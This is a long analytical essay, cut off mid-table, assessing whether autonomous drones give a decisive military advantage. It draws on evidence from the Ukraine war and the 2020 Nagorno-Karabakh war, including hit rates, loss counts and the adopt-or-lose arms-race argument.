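# Does battlefield autonomy give a decisive military advantage? The evidence and what it means for arms races

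## What is claimed for autonomous weapons, and what would count as evidence

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons since 2012. Their military value has become a pressing question since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both armies now use enormous numbers of drones (uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles), and engineers on both sides keep automating more of the pilot's work.

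Many officials and analysts have concluded from that war that a force which declines or delays autonomy will lose to one that does not. This adopt-or-lose premise is a claim about how wars turn out, so evidence can support or weaken it. But much of the evidence people cite for it concerns drones flown by human pilots.

### The adopt-or-lose premise

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI is "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival." He thinks Ukraine has to make decisions faster than its larger and richer enemy. NDTV republished the interview as *Ukraine Bets On Battlefield AI As The Race For Weapons Autonomy Intensifies*.

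The American version is older and broader. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, quoted in Bowne (2023), *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, warned that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with irrelevant "legacy systems". In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further. Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race and concludes that "therefore speed wins". He told his commanders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what its users intend. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes his under secretary, Emil Michael, equating speed with victory.

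Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, explains the theory behind such statements in *Ukraine's Drone War*. He uses the term "hyperwar", introduced in a 2017 US Naval Institute article, for fighting in which AI, sensors and autonomous systems let forces observe, decide and act at machine speed. He argues that the advantage goes to whichever side can process information, command its forces and strike faster and on a larger scale.

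These people make claims of different strength. The weak claim is that a force with no autonomy at all is at a disadvantage. Tsvok mostly stays within it, since he also told the Associated Press that the goal is efficiency and not "100% autonomy". The strong claim is that the side that adopts autonomy first, or more fully, wins. Hegseth's and Michael's arguments depend on the strong claim. So does a 2026 article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's journal, which argued that whichever side gains the greater advantage in autonomous systems will have the upper hand in the next phase of the arms race. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, adds a deadline. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, he gives Ukraine until 2027 to master AI-powered drone warfare.

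A government that believes only the weak form can wait to see what works, buy it, and perhaps agree to limits on the riskiest weapons, but one that believes the strong form will see waiting as a mistake. Hegseth's step from "race" to "speed wins" holds only if the race has a finish line or a lead persists, and the memorandum offers no battlefield result to show either. It also covers much more than weapons, since five of its seven flagship projects concern simulation, intelligence or office software. Game theorists need the same evidence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) analyses races in which pressing ahead is each side's best choice whatever the others do, and autonomous weapons fit that description only if something like Hegseth's premise is true.

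### From remote piloting to swarms

Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous", which covers several different kinds of machine. The table sets out five steps, according to how tasks are divided between people and the machine.

| Step | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Keeps the vehicle stable | Steers over a radio, satellite or cable link, chooses the target, strikes |
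| Autonomous navigation | Finds the way to a set point, if need be without satellite positioning | Sets the destination and decides on any attack |
| Terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch to the target, even if the link fails | Finds and chooses the target |
| Autonomous target selection | Searches for, chooses and attacks a target after launch | Decides what kind of target to look for, and where and when to launch |
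| Swarm | Shares information among several drones and divides tasks between them | Varies: may approve each attack, or only the mission |

The steps are functions that engineers can combine, and a drone may have one without the others. Ukrainian firms sell many of them as small add-on modules, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early-2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and US manufacturers for the study.

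Remote piloting produced one of the most striking results of the war. Ukraine, which had almost no navy left by March 2022, sent small explosive boats against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Operators ashore steered each boat throughout, using its camera and satellite link. Kasapoğlu credits Ukrainian forces with destroying or damaging roughly 30 percent of the naval forces centred on that fleet. He considers the communications link the decisive factor in making the attacks possible, and argues that keeping humans in control got the boats into combat sooner than anyone could have developed and certified a fully autonomous system.

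Autonomous navigation is in use for routine work. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in November 2026 that it was scaling up a system in which drones take off one after another and fly to a set point without GPS. The ministry says the system already helps deliver supplies at the front, according to Ukrinform's *Міноборони та Brave1 масштабують технологію групового керування дронами, стійку до РЕБ*. Mass use of ground robots came well before self-driving. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. A month after that record, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) presented one brigade's combat test of AI navigation for a ground robot as a world first.

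Terminal guidance is the form of autonomy that has spread furthest in attack drones. The pilot finds a vehicle and locks the software onto its image, and the drone then pursues it alone. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, said of the Russian versions in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that the operator still has to determine the target, and the drone is increasingly able to chase it after that. By the time of the CSIS study, lock-on range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre on average. Interviewees also credited machine guidance with large gains in hit rate, a claim that needs to be examined separately.

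Autonomous target selection has reached the battlefield, though how often it is used is hard to establish. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian strike drone that identifies and selects its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the case. Investigators found a commercial Nvidia minicomputer where the antenna should have been. Dominican Republic Post's *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, adds that the drone could steer itself to the type of object its makers had programmed it to spot, probably propane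 tanks. The drone therefore selected a particular target within a category that people had chosen. Such cases remain exceptions. McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) judges that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived", but considers it plausible that hundreds to thousands of them will be operating within a few years.

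Swarms are the least settled step. The CSIS interviewers found only small-scale experiments in early 2025, and no group of drones that communicated, decided and adapted together. The defence ministry's supply flights use group control, which lets drones travel together but does not by itself make them a swarm.

### Most drone evidence is evidence about pilots

Kasapoğlu gives estimates that drones caused 70–80 percent of Russian and Ukrainian casualties in 2025. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, puts their share of battlefield strikes above 95 percent. Neither figure separates drones that a pilot flew all the way to the target from drones whose software made the final approach. According to the CSIS study, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly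 2 million drones it built that year. That share has presumably risen a good deal since, but much of what people know about drone warfare dates from the years when AI-enhanced drones were rare.

Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often say "autonomous" where they mean "unmanned". *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, an opinion piece in Arab News, describes a "fully autonomous" assault in which drones and ground robots forced Russian troops to surrender with no Ukrainian soldier taking part directly. The absence of infantry does not show that the machines steered themselves. According to the CSIS study, people remotely operated every machine in a similar all-robot attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024.

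### Engagement, campaign and war

An advantage at one level of war may not carry over to the next. In an engagement, a single attack on a single target, an advantage shows up as a higher hit rate, fewer drones per kill or fewer dead operators. In a campaign, which runs for months, it shows up as ground taken or held, supply lines cut, or a coast that enemy ships can no longer approach. In the war as a whole, it means that one side can impose its terms or can no longer be forced to accept the other's. An advantage is decisive when it is large and lasting enough to settle a campaign or the war.

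Gains at the lowest level do not always carry over in full to the levels above. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones a day and hits a target with 30 of them. New software doubles the hit rate, which would allow 60 hits, but the unit's scouts find only 40 targets a day, so hits rise by only a third. If the enemy responds by moving at night and in smaller groups, and the scouts then find only 25 targets, the unit destroys less than it did before the upgrade, though needing fewer drones is still a benefit. Even a well-measured hit rate therefore cannot by itself establish the strong form of the premise.

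### Four tests

The test of autonomy is whether it brings more benefit than spending the same money and effort on the best alternative without it. Comparing a self-guiding drone with a radio-controlled one under heavy jamming favors autonomy, because commanders have other options. They can use drones that trail an optical cable, which jammers cannot affect and which, according to Arab News, strike up to 30 km from the front line. They can also train more pilots or fire more artillery. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists less reliance on operators, resistance to jamming and quicker decisions among autonomy's potential benefits, and the CSIS study reports that soldiers learn to use self-guiding drones in 30 minutes to a day.

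The gain also has to last once the enemy adopts countermeasures. Software that recognises vehicles can fail when snow covers the terrain or when the enemy changes how a vehicle looks. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone raid on Russian air bases, the Russians put tyres and fresh paint on their aircraft to confuse such software. The CSIS interviewees thought AI was good at seeing through camouflage and decoys, but conceded that the models need constant retraining. Results from a new system's first weeks are therefore incomplete evidence.

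Another question is whether autonomy changes the results of campaigns. The evidence would be kilometres of ground gained or lost, supplies and losses over months, compared with what the same force would have achieved with piloted drones. The Black Sea boats did change the results of a campaign, but they were remotely piloted, so that success can't be credited to autonomy.

Finally, for the advantage to be decisive, the copying lag, the time the other side takes to match or counter it, must be long enough for the leading side to exploit its lead. CSIS's interviewees put the lag for hardware at a matter of weeks and hoped that encryption would protect software for longer. But Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage was unencrypted and readable. The computer that ran it is not sold in Russia, but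 Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, points out that resale markets supply it anyway. A lag of three months might be enough for a surprise offensive that ends a short war. In a war that has lasted more than four years, a side would have to make unusually large gains in those three months.

The weak form of the premise requires that autonomy beat the alternatives and keep doing so after the enemy reacts. The strong form also requires campaign results and a lead that lasts long enough to use. Evidence could easily confirm the weak form without supporting the strong one.

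### Why wartime data mislead

Nearly all the numbers come from people with a stake in them. Fedorov gave his 95 percent figure while calling for a new "Army of Robots". Kasapoğlu repeats the Ukrainian General Staff's claim that ground robots can cut casualties by up to 30 percent. He also writes that the robots account for 90 percent of "military activity" in contested areas such as Pokrovsk, without defining the term. Mission counts like the 30,000 for October include supply runs and evacuations. They measure effort, which can be high whether operations are going well or badly.

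Manufacturers are not neutral either. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, and demonstrated it on images with a percentage above each vehicle. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. Both claims may be true, because a confidence score covers only the vehicles the software has detected, and the officer was describing targets it missed.

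Hit rates that analysts derive from published video are also too high, because people share clips of drones hitting tanks but not of drones that lose their link and drop into a field. Fully autonomous weapons may leave no video to count. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the researcher Gerald Mako points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave neither operator logs nor video. The article is about a claim that ten Ukrainian drones hunted and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar in 2024. The claim comes from a single drone developer. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially fields no such weapons.

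Governments thus have reason to exaggerate AI when they seek money and allies, and to play it down when they face legal scrutiny. Both armies maintain that a human commander makes the final choice when their battle-management software proposes targets. Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera that it is "impossible to find out" whether this is true. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. If he is right, it will matter more whether commanders really make the final choice.

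Even if everyone were honest, the hardest problem would remain, which is that too much else changed while guidance software spread. Ukraine also expanded drone production and pilot training, deployed thousands of ground robots and built up its shared battle-data systems. Russia adopted cable-guided drones, switched to infiltrating in groups of two to five men, and doubled its monthly launches of long-range attack drones between May 2025 and May 2026. A before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of all these changes to the software. The software will also look better than it is if the best units receive it first, and worse if commanders save the drones that have it for the most heavily jammed sectors. A fair trial would have the same crews fly drones with and without the software against similar targets in the same weeks, and would count every launch, including drones that never reached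 a target.

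## Case studies of the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in the autumn of 2020 was the standard example of a war won by drones. The war lasted 44 days and had a clear result, and photographs recorded each side's losses in unusual detail. But human pilots flew most of the drones that mattered, and Azerbaijan also had more money, a powerful ally and a badly prepared opponent.

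### The 44-day war

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders, and most of its people were Armenian. In a war that ended in 1994, Armenian forces won control of it and seven surrounding Azerbaijani districts. On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked along the whole front to take them back.

*Azerbaijan's Victory* (Anglim, 2021) follows the ground campaign. Azerbaijan's push in the north stalled in mountain fighting. In the south, its forces advanced through more open country, took the town of Zangilan, near the Iranian border, on 20 October, and then turned north towards Shusha. Shusha overlooks the Lachin corridor, the only supply route between Armenia and the Karabakh capital, Stepanakert. Azerbaijani special forces captured the town in early November, and Armenia accepted a Russian-brokered truce within days. Azerbaijan kept the territory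 it had taken, and Armenia handed over the districts around Karabakh it still held.

Azerbaijan won the war but lost many soldiers. It announced 2,783 killed, and Armenia at least 2,718, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Casualty Counts from the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh War* (2020). *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) gives later, higher figures of almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing and at least 2,900 Azerbaijanis dead. By Hecht's figures, Azerbaijan lost nearly three soldiers for every four Armenia lost, despite its use of drones.

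### From decoys to supply roads

Azerbaijan relied on two kinds of armed drone. It bought the Bayraktar TB2 from Turkey only months before the war. A crew on the ground flies the TB2 remotely, and it can strike targets up to 8 kilometres away with small laser-guided weapons. Loitering munitions, such as the Israeli-made Harop, circle over an area and then dive into a target, destroying themselves.

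Azerbaijan began the campaign by flying Antonov An-2s, slow Soviet-era biplanes it had fitted with remote controls, towards the Armenian lines as bait. When an Armenian crew switched on its radar to track one, it revealed its position, because a radar's signals can be traced to their source. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on such signals, and loitering munitions then attacked the radar and its launchers. Turkish electronic warfare equipment blinded many of the radars that were still working. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, report that Azerbaijan had about sixty converted An-2s at one airfield shortly before the war.

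The TB2s could then operate over the front with little danger. According to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, they flew too high for most of Armenia's Soviet-era missiles to reach, even when the missile crews could see them. Hecht gives a somewhat different explanation. The TB2 could fire from farther away than Armenia's short-range missiles could hit an aircraft of its size. The radars of Armenia's longer-range systems filtered out small, slow objects to spare crews false alarms from birds, so they never detected the drones.

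By Anglim's count, the Armenians lost fourteen short-range missile launchers, four launchers of the larger S-300 type and eight radars in the first few days. A former commander of the Karabakh forces, quoted in The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war*, said that half the air defences and 40 percent of the artillery were lost on the first morning. If he was right, it is surprising that the front largely held for the next two weeks. Kofman (2020), in *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, notes a considerable lag between the damage from the air and Azerbaijan's gains on the ground.

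During that lag, the drones attacked the army behind the front line. Hecht finds that artillery made up 38 percent of the drone kills confirmed by photographs or video, trucks 28 percent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22 percent. Azerbaijan seems to have aimed to cut the front-line troops off from supporting fire, reserves and ammunition. On 1 October, drones caught an armoured force gathering for a counterattack in the north and destroyed many of its tanks. Mountain roads had protected the defenders in earlier fighting, but Whelan explains in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War* that there were so few roads that anyone watching from above could now predict where reinforcements would drive.

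### What the loss counts cover

Azerbaijan's defence ministry published running totals of Armenian equipment losses that were unreliable from the start. Azernews' *Azerbaijan publicizes list of destroyed military equipment of Armenian forces* (2020) reported that by the evening of 2 October the ministry claimed up to 230 tanks and other armoured vehicles, more than independent researchers have confirmed as destroyed in the whole war. Hecht tracked the ministry's daily statements and found that its count of destroyed air-defence systems was 61 on 7 October, 27 two days later, and 73 in President Ilham Aliyev's final statement. Armenia exaggerated at least as much, claiming to have shot down 264 drones, while Calcara and colleagues could list only 26 using visual evidence.

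The best data come from Oryx (2020), a website whose contributors record only vehicles they can see in photographs or video and, where the footage allows, name the weapon that hit them. Their list has 1,676 Armenian losses, of which 844 were destroyed and 796 captured, against 243 Azerbaijani losses, of which 139 were destroyed. Hecht used an October 2021 version of the list to check Aliyev's claims and confirmed nearly 60 percent of the equipment that Aliyev said his forces had destroyed. Drones destroyed about three quarters of the confirmed equipment, or 563 targets, an average of 13 a day. If they destroyed the same share of everything Aliyev claimed, the average would be 22 a day, which is a serious rate of loss for a small army but not an overwhelming one.

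The list is also biased towards attacks that were filmed. A drone films its own attacks, and Azerbaijan published the successful ones, while an artillery crew or an infantryman with a rocket launcher usually films nothing. This makes Armenian losses look larger relative to Azerbaijani ones and raises the share of Armenian losses attributed to drones. The ratio of recorded tank losses fell as the list grew, which suggests such a bias. On 2 November 2020, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020), the list showed 177 Armenian tanks lost against 26 Azerbaijani ones, or almost seven to one. It now shows 255 against 62, or about four to one. Hecht points to an error in the other direction. Many trucks burned so far behind the front that only aircraft or drones are likely to have hit them, so the number of drone kills may be well above 563.

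The record, like the published clips from Ukraine, is not enough to calculate a usable hit rate. It also leaves out much of what the infantry did. Nearly as many Armenian vehicles were captured as destroyed, and capturing them required soldiers on the ground.

### How much of this was autonomous

Operators steered the An-2s and the TB2s by remote control. A TB2 crew member chose each target through the aircraft's camera and kept a laser on it to guide the bomb. This counts as remote piloting in the earlier table.

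Loitering munitions are harder to classify. An operator can pick the Harop's target through its camera, but the weapon can also home in on radar signals on its own. The second mode is a narrow form of autonomous target selection, since the weapon attacks whichever radar of a set type it detects in its search area. The Harpy, an older Israeli design, works only this way. Calcara and colleagues name the Harpy among the weapons that hit Armenia's S-300s but omit it from their inventory of Azerbaijan's munitions. Oryx lists losses as "destroyed by loitering munition" without distinguishing the two modes.

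The entries do allow an upper limit. The table counts destroyed Armenian equipment in Oryx's itemised list according to the weapon it names. (The itemised entries differ by a few vehicles from Oryx's own subtotals.)

| Destroyed Armenian equipment | TB2 | Loitering munition | Spike anti-tank missile | Weapon unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 85 | 13 | 23 | 23 | 144 |
| Guns and howitzers | 147 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 164 |
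| Rocket launchers | 61 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 75 |
| Air-defence missile systems and radars | 25 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 47 |

In these four groups, piloted TB2s are credited with 74 percent of the kills and loitering munitions with 11 percent. Even if every loitering munition had chosen its own target, which is very unlikely, autonomy would account for only about one kill in nine. But loitering munitions have a much larger share of the air-defence kills, 38 percent, and those kills let the TB2s operate. A small amount of autonomy could therefore have mattered more than its share of all kills would suggest. Hecht also cautions that TB2s filmed strikes by loitering munitions, so some kills in the first column may belong in the second.

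He also notes that neither side used swarms. People coordinated the drones, decoys, jammers and artillery.

### The case that drones decided the war

A study by the analyst Uzi Rubin, quoted by Hecht, makes the strong claim that Azerbaijan's drones destroyed the air defences and then ground the Armenian army down until it was helpless, so the infantry only had to walk in. Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, similarly called Turkey's use of drones in Libya, Syria and elsewhere "game changing", according to Anglim. *Game of drones in the South Caucasus*, a commentary from the Topchubashov Center, an Azerbaijani think tank, reports that Arayik Harutyunyan, the leader of the defeated Karabakh Armenians, also acknowledged the drones' decisive effect.

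Comparing 2020 with the fighting just before it gives a better argument. In April 2016 Azerbaijan attacked along the Karabakh front, used Israeli loitering munitions, and took a couple of hills. In July 2020 the two armies clashed on the border. Azerbaijan again used advanced Israeli drones, and it lost 12 soldiers to Armenia's 5. Ten weeks later it began the war in which it defeated the Armenian army. Hecht says Azerbaijan's only change in between was adding the TB2 drone. If so, the comparison is close to a controlled experiment on the TB2's effect.

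But the TB2 was only part of the help Turkey gave Azerbaijan. *Technological determinism or strategic advantage*, a comparison of the two Karabakh wars, describes joint exercises in Azerbaijan that summer, after which Turkey left behind F-16 fighters and rocket artillery along with the drones. Russian sources say that some 600 Turkish officers helped run the operation. Turkey also sent Syrian mercenaries for the first waves of the assault, and according to one report, 541 of 2,580 died. Azerbaijan therefore gained a new weapon, experienced staff officers and expendable infantry within the same few weeks, so the July comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

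The ground fighting also appears to have been hard for the infantry. Repeated attacks failed in the first days, and Armenian units were still counterattacking near the end. The clearest case is Shusha, whose fall ended the war. Calcara and colleagues describe how about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach it. Fog grounded the drones, so the attackers used rocket-propelled grenades, portable missiles and artillery against some 2,000 defenders with tanks. Drones did not win that battle, but they had spent six weeks destroying the reserves and supplies that might have saved the town, so their absence from the battle does not show that they were unimportant to its fall.

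Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan would not have achieved its success without drones, but that drones did not win the war by themselves. He thinks the data cannot support a more exact conclusion, and he seems to be right.

### Hiders and finders

Calcara and colleagues try to explain why the same drones did well in some wars and badly in others. They start from the political scientist Stephen Biddle's argument that, since about 1900, firepower has been so deadly that armies survive only through demanding skills such as cover, concealment, dispersion and close cooperation between different arms. In his view, mastery of these skills explains victory in land warfare better than equipment does.

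The article extends this to the air. From the 1960s, better sensors and guided missiles meant that each side could usually hit whatever it could see. Since then, aircraft and air defences have each tried to find the other while staying hidden. A battery needs radar to find aircraft, but a radar that transmits can be located. An aircraft has to search the ground for targets while exposed in open sky. The defender therefore needs several kinds of radar and missile that share data, so that a crew can fire without revealing itself for long. The attacker needs reconnaissance, jamming, decoys and trained planners. On this view, a drone is one more aircraft that has to avoid being seen, and it does well when the people operating and supporting it are better at hiding and finding than their opponents.

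The article tests this view against three claims that it draws from enthusiasts for drones:

- Drones favour the attacker. If so, they should suffer few losses, or strike successfully over defended territory, or systematically destroy air defences.
- Drones help the weak. If so, weaker sides should turn to them, above all when they are losing.
- Drones make close combat obsolete. If so, infantry fighting and soldiers' skill should matter less.

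The article's test cases are western Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war and Nagorno-Karabakh. They were chosen because commentators had already presented them as drone wars, which makes them the most likely places to find a revolution in warfare. The quality of air defences and jamming also varied a good deal between and within these wars. The evidence comes from news reports, think-tank studies and open-source assessments.

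Libya gives the theory its best support, because the Turkish TB2 drone stayed much the same throughout the war while its success varied with the equipment and skill around it. The Tripoli government flew TB2s, and its rival, General Khalifa Haftar's army, flew Chinese drones that the United Arab Emirates supplied and operated. Haftar's forces had modern Russian-made Pantsir missiles, and the Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones by mid-2020. In November 2019 Turkey deployed surface-to-air missiles and the KORAL jamming system, which blinded Haftar's air defences and let the government's drones resume their strikes. In May 2020 Haftar's crews switched off their radars, aimed with cameras instead, and again shot down several drones, but too late to save the campaign.

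In Syria, Turkish forces hit the Syrian army hard around Idlib in early 2020. They located soldiers by hacking their phones and jammed the air-defence radars before sending in drones. The Syrians then switched from mobile phones to paper messages, and Turkey's advantage quickly shrank. Rebel groups also flew small drones, which had little effect on the fighting.

The article argues that Azerbaijan won the contest of hiding and finding because Armenia was so bad at it. Armenian missiles mostly dated from the 1960s and 1970s, the batteries could not share data, and the crews were poorly trained. Armenia later brought in newer equipment, including the Russian Polye-21 jammer, which CSIS says disrupted Azerbaijani drones for only four days. As Armenia was losing, it fired ballistic missiles rather than turning to drones. The article concludes that drones did not favour the attacker, help the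 weaker side or end close combat in any of the three wars.

The article is careful, but its test favours the theory more than it appears to. Taken alone, the Karabakh case shows two of the signs that the article lists for an attacker's advantage, since drones struck over defended territory and systematically destroyed air defences. The article attributes this to Armenian weakness. That explanation is plausible because other defenders did better against the same aircraft, but the claim that the more skilful side wins is hard to refute if observers judge skill partly by who won. The shifts within the wars in Libya and Syria avoid this problem because the change in equipment or behaviour came before the change in results.

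Calcara and colleagues blame Armenian troops for moving in the open and failing to disperse or use camouflage. Hecht and Kofman disagree, although they were not writing in reply. Hecht doubts that better habits would have saved the troops, because much of the terrain has no tall vegetation, some videos show drones finding vehicles under nets and among trees, and an army that stays hidden cannot bring up reserves. Kofman thinks that cheap sensors have cancelled many of the benefits of terrain and camouflage, and that dispersal may do little against loitering munitions. If they are right, it is becoming easier to find forces than to hide them, and skill alone can no longer protect an army, which would also need weapons that shoot drones down.

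Hecht also disputes the claim that drones don't help the weak. He thinks they are a useful addition for a country with a large modern air force, but an enormous gain for a state that can't afford one and for groups such as Hezbollah. Azerbaijan was stronger than Armenia, but weak by the standards of countries that usually win wars from the air. Both positions can be true, because drones can greatly improve a weak air force without enabling the poorer side to win.

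The article acknowledges that it examines campaigns rather than wider strategy, and that it covers only the drones of its time, mainly large ones weighing over 600 kilograms. It does not cover the small FPV drones that both armies later used in Ukraine.

### Money, allies and terrain

In 2000 Armenia and Azerbaijan spent about the same on defence. By 2020, after years of oil and gas income, Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion a year to Armenia's $638 million, according to the figures in Calcara and colleagues. This money bought the drones, so the budget and the drones are not separate causes. It also paid for modern rocket artillery and a larger army, which would have given Azerbaijan an edge even without drones.

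Armenia widened the gap. It had seen loitering munitions in 2016 and had four years to respond, but Kofman points out that it spent money on second-hand Osa missile launchers from Jordan, an old type that proved nearly useless against TB2s. He thinks Armenia could have fought better but would probably have lost anyway. Hecht, by contrast, describes the Armenians as no less well equipped or proficient than the troops who attacked them. The casualty figures fit his description of the ground forces, but the air defences collapsed, which fits Kofman's account.

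The mountains helped Armenian troops hold in the north but interfered with their radars everywhere. The flatter ground in the south suited an attacker, and Azerbaijan broke through there. Azerbaijan also surrounds much of Karabakh, so its drones never had far to fly. Even at its widest, the enclave lies only 70 kilometres from the Azerbaijani border. A country that had to send drones over hundreds of kilometres of defended territory could not count on similar results.

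### The war Azerbaijan lost

Azerbaijan also had more troops and weapons than Armenia in the war of 1991–94. It had a fair number of combat aircraft, while Armenia had practically none and little to shoot them down with. Azerbaijan lost that war but won in 2020, and *Technological determinism or strategic advantage* uses this reversal to argue that technology explains neither result.

Its explanation is political. In the early 1990s Armenia had a stable leadership, many experienced officers from the Soviet army, and good relations with Russia, Iran and the West. In Azerbaijan, rival factions were fighting for power in Baku, and each major defeat brought a change of leader. When someone united the country, the army improved at once. Under Abulfaz Elchibey it took about 40 percent of Nagorno-Karabakh in an offensive in the summer of 1992.

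By 2020 the positions had switched. Aliyev had controlled Azerbaijan for 17 years, while Armenia's government had come to power in a 2018 revolution and was still fighting the old elite, including over posts in the army. Turkey joined in on Azerbaijan's side. Russia, Armenia's formal ally, held back until the end.

Comparing the 1990s war with the 2020 war shows that owning aircraft is not enough to win if an army can't use them, and it undermines any claim that the technology made victory inevitable. It is weaker evidence that drones mattered little in 2020, because the air power of the two wars was very different. Whelan describes how poor training and maintenance kept aircraft from having much effect in the 1990s, when both countries were building armies from Soviet leftovers. In 2020, with Turkish help, Azerbaijan had aircraft that trained crews could fly safely and repeatedly over the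 front. Politics, money and training also changed between the wars, and two wars are too few to separate their effects from those of the equipment.

### What one lopsided war can establish

The Nagorno-Karabakh war provides very little evidence on whether autonomy beats the best alternative, because Azerbaijan relied mostly on that alternative, remotely piloted drones. The war is better suited to comparing drones with crewed aircraft. Hecht believes that a modern air force like Israel's would have done at least as well, with heavier bombs. Azerbaijan did not have one, and its crewed aircraft flew only about 600 sorties. Remotely piloted drones therefore gave it a capability it could not easily have got otherwise, which is good evidence for buying drones but not for automating them.

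Defenders in Libya and Syria adapted to drones within days or months, and the Russian jammer had some effect in Karabakh, but Armenia still had not solved the problem two years later. When fighting broke out again in September 2022, TB2s destroyed two more S-300 missile batteries, according to Janovsky, Mitzer and colleagues (2022). A poor country with old equipment may take years to counter a threat that Russia or Turkey would counter in weeks.

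This war differs from most evidence on drones in that Azerbaijan took territory and its drones contributed substantially. Its lead in drones lasted long enough to use because the war took 44 days and Armenia's better defences arrived late and in small numbers. Azerbaijan also kept its gains. Janovsky, Mitzer and colleagues (2023) record in *Documenting Equipment Losses During The September 2023 Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* that the remaining Armenian forces in Karabakh agreed to give up their weapons in September 2023, after another short offensive. This is perhaps the best available example of an advantage in drones, together with other strengths, helping to settle a conflict.

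The war is weak evidence of how an army would fare against an equal opponent. Azerbaijan chose to attack when its enemy was weak and isolated. Had it faced an army with layered air defences and a comparable fleet of drones, both sides might have lost drones at the rates seen in Libya, and the war could have lasted much longer than 44 days. Kofman warned within weeks of the truce against carelessly applying the war's lessons to Russia or China. The war does support the narrower worry that an army can lose quickly to piloted drones after ignoring a visible threat for four years, even if neither side fields an autonomous one.

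## Hit rates in Ukraine with and without machine guidance

People steered nearly all the drones over Karabakh, so nobody can work out from that war what autonomy adds. Ukraine offers better evidence, because crews on the same front use FPV drones with and without machine guidance. A small camera and computer let an ordinary FPV drone fly the last few hundred metres by itself. Soldiers, manufacturers and researchers have all estimated the difference this makes, and the best-known estimate is three to four times as many hits. For a crew that already flies reasonably well, the evidence points to a smaller gain, probably less than double.

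### What piloted drones hit

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak army officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV drone team in the Donbas, in an area with some of the heaviest fighting on the front, and recorded what happened to the team's drones. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target, counting a hit only if the drone reached the right target, struck it and exploded.

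He also gives the causes of most of the failures. The table lists them per 100 sorties, assuming he assigned each failure a single cause.

| What happened | Sorties per 100 |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43 |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31 |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10 |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about | about 3 |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3 |
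| Everything else, such as crashes into trees and flat batteries | about 10 (by subtraction) |

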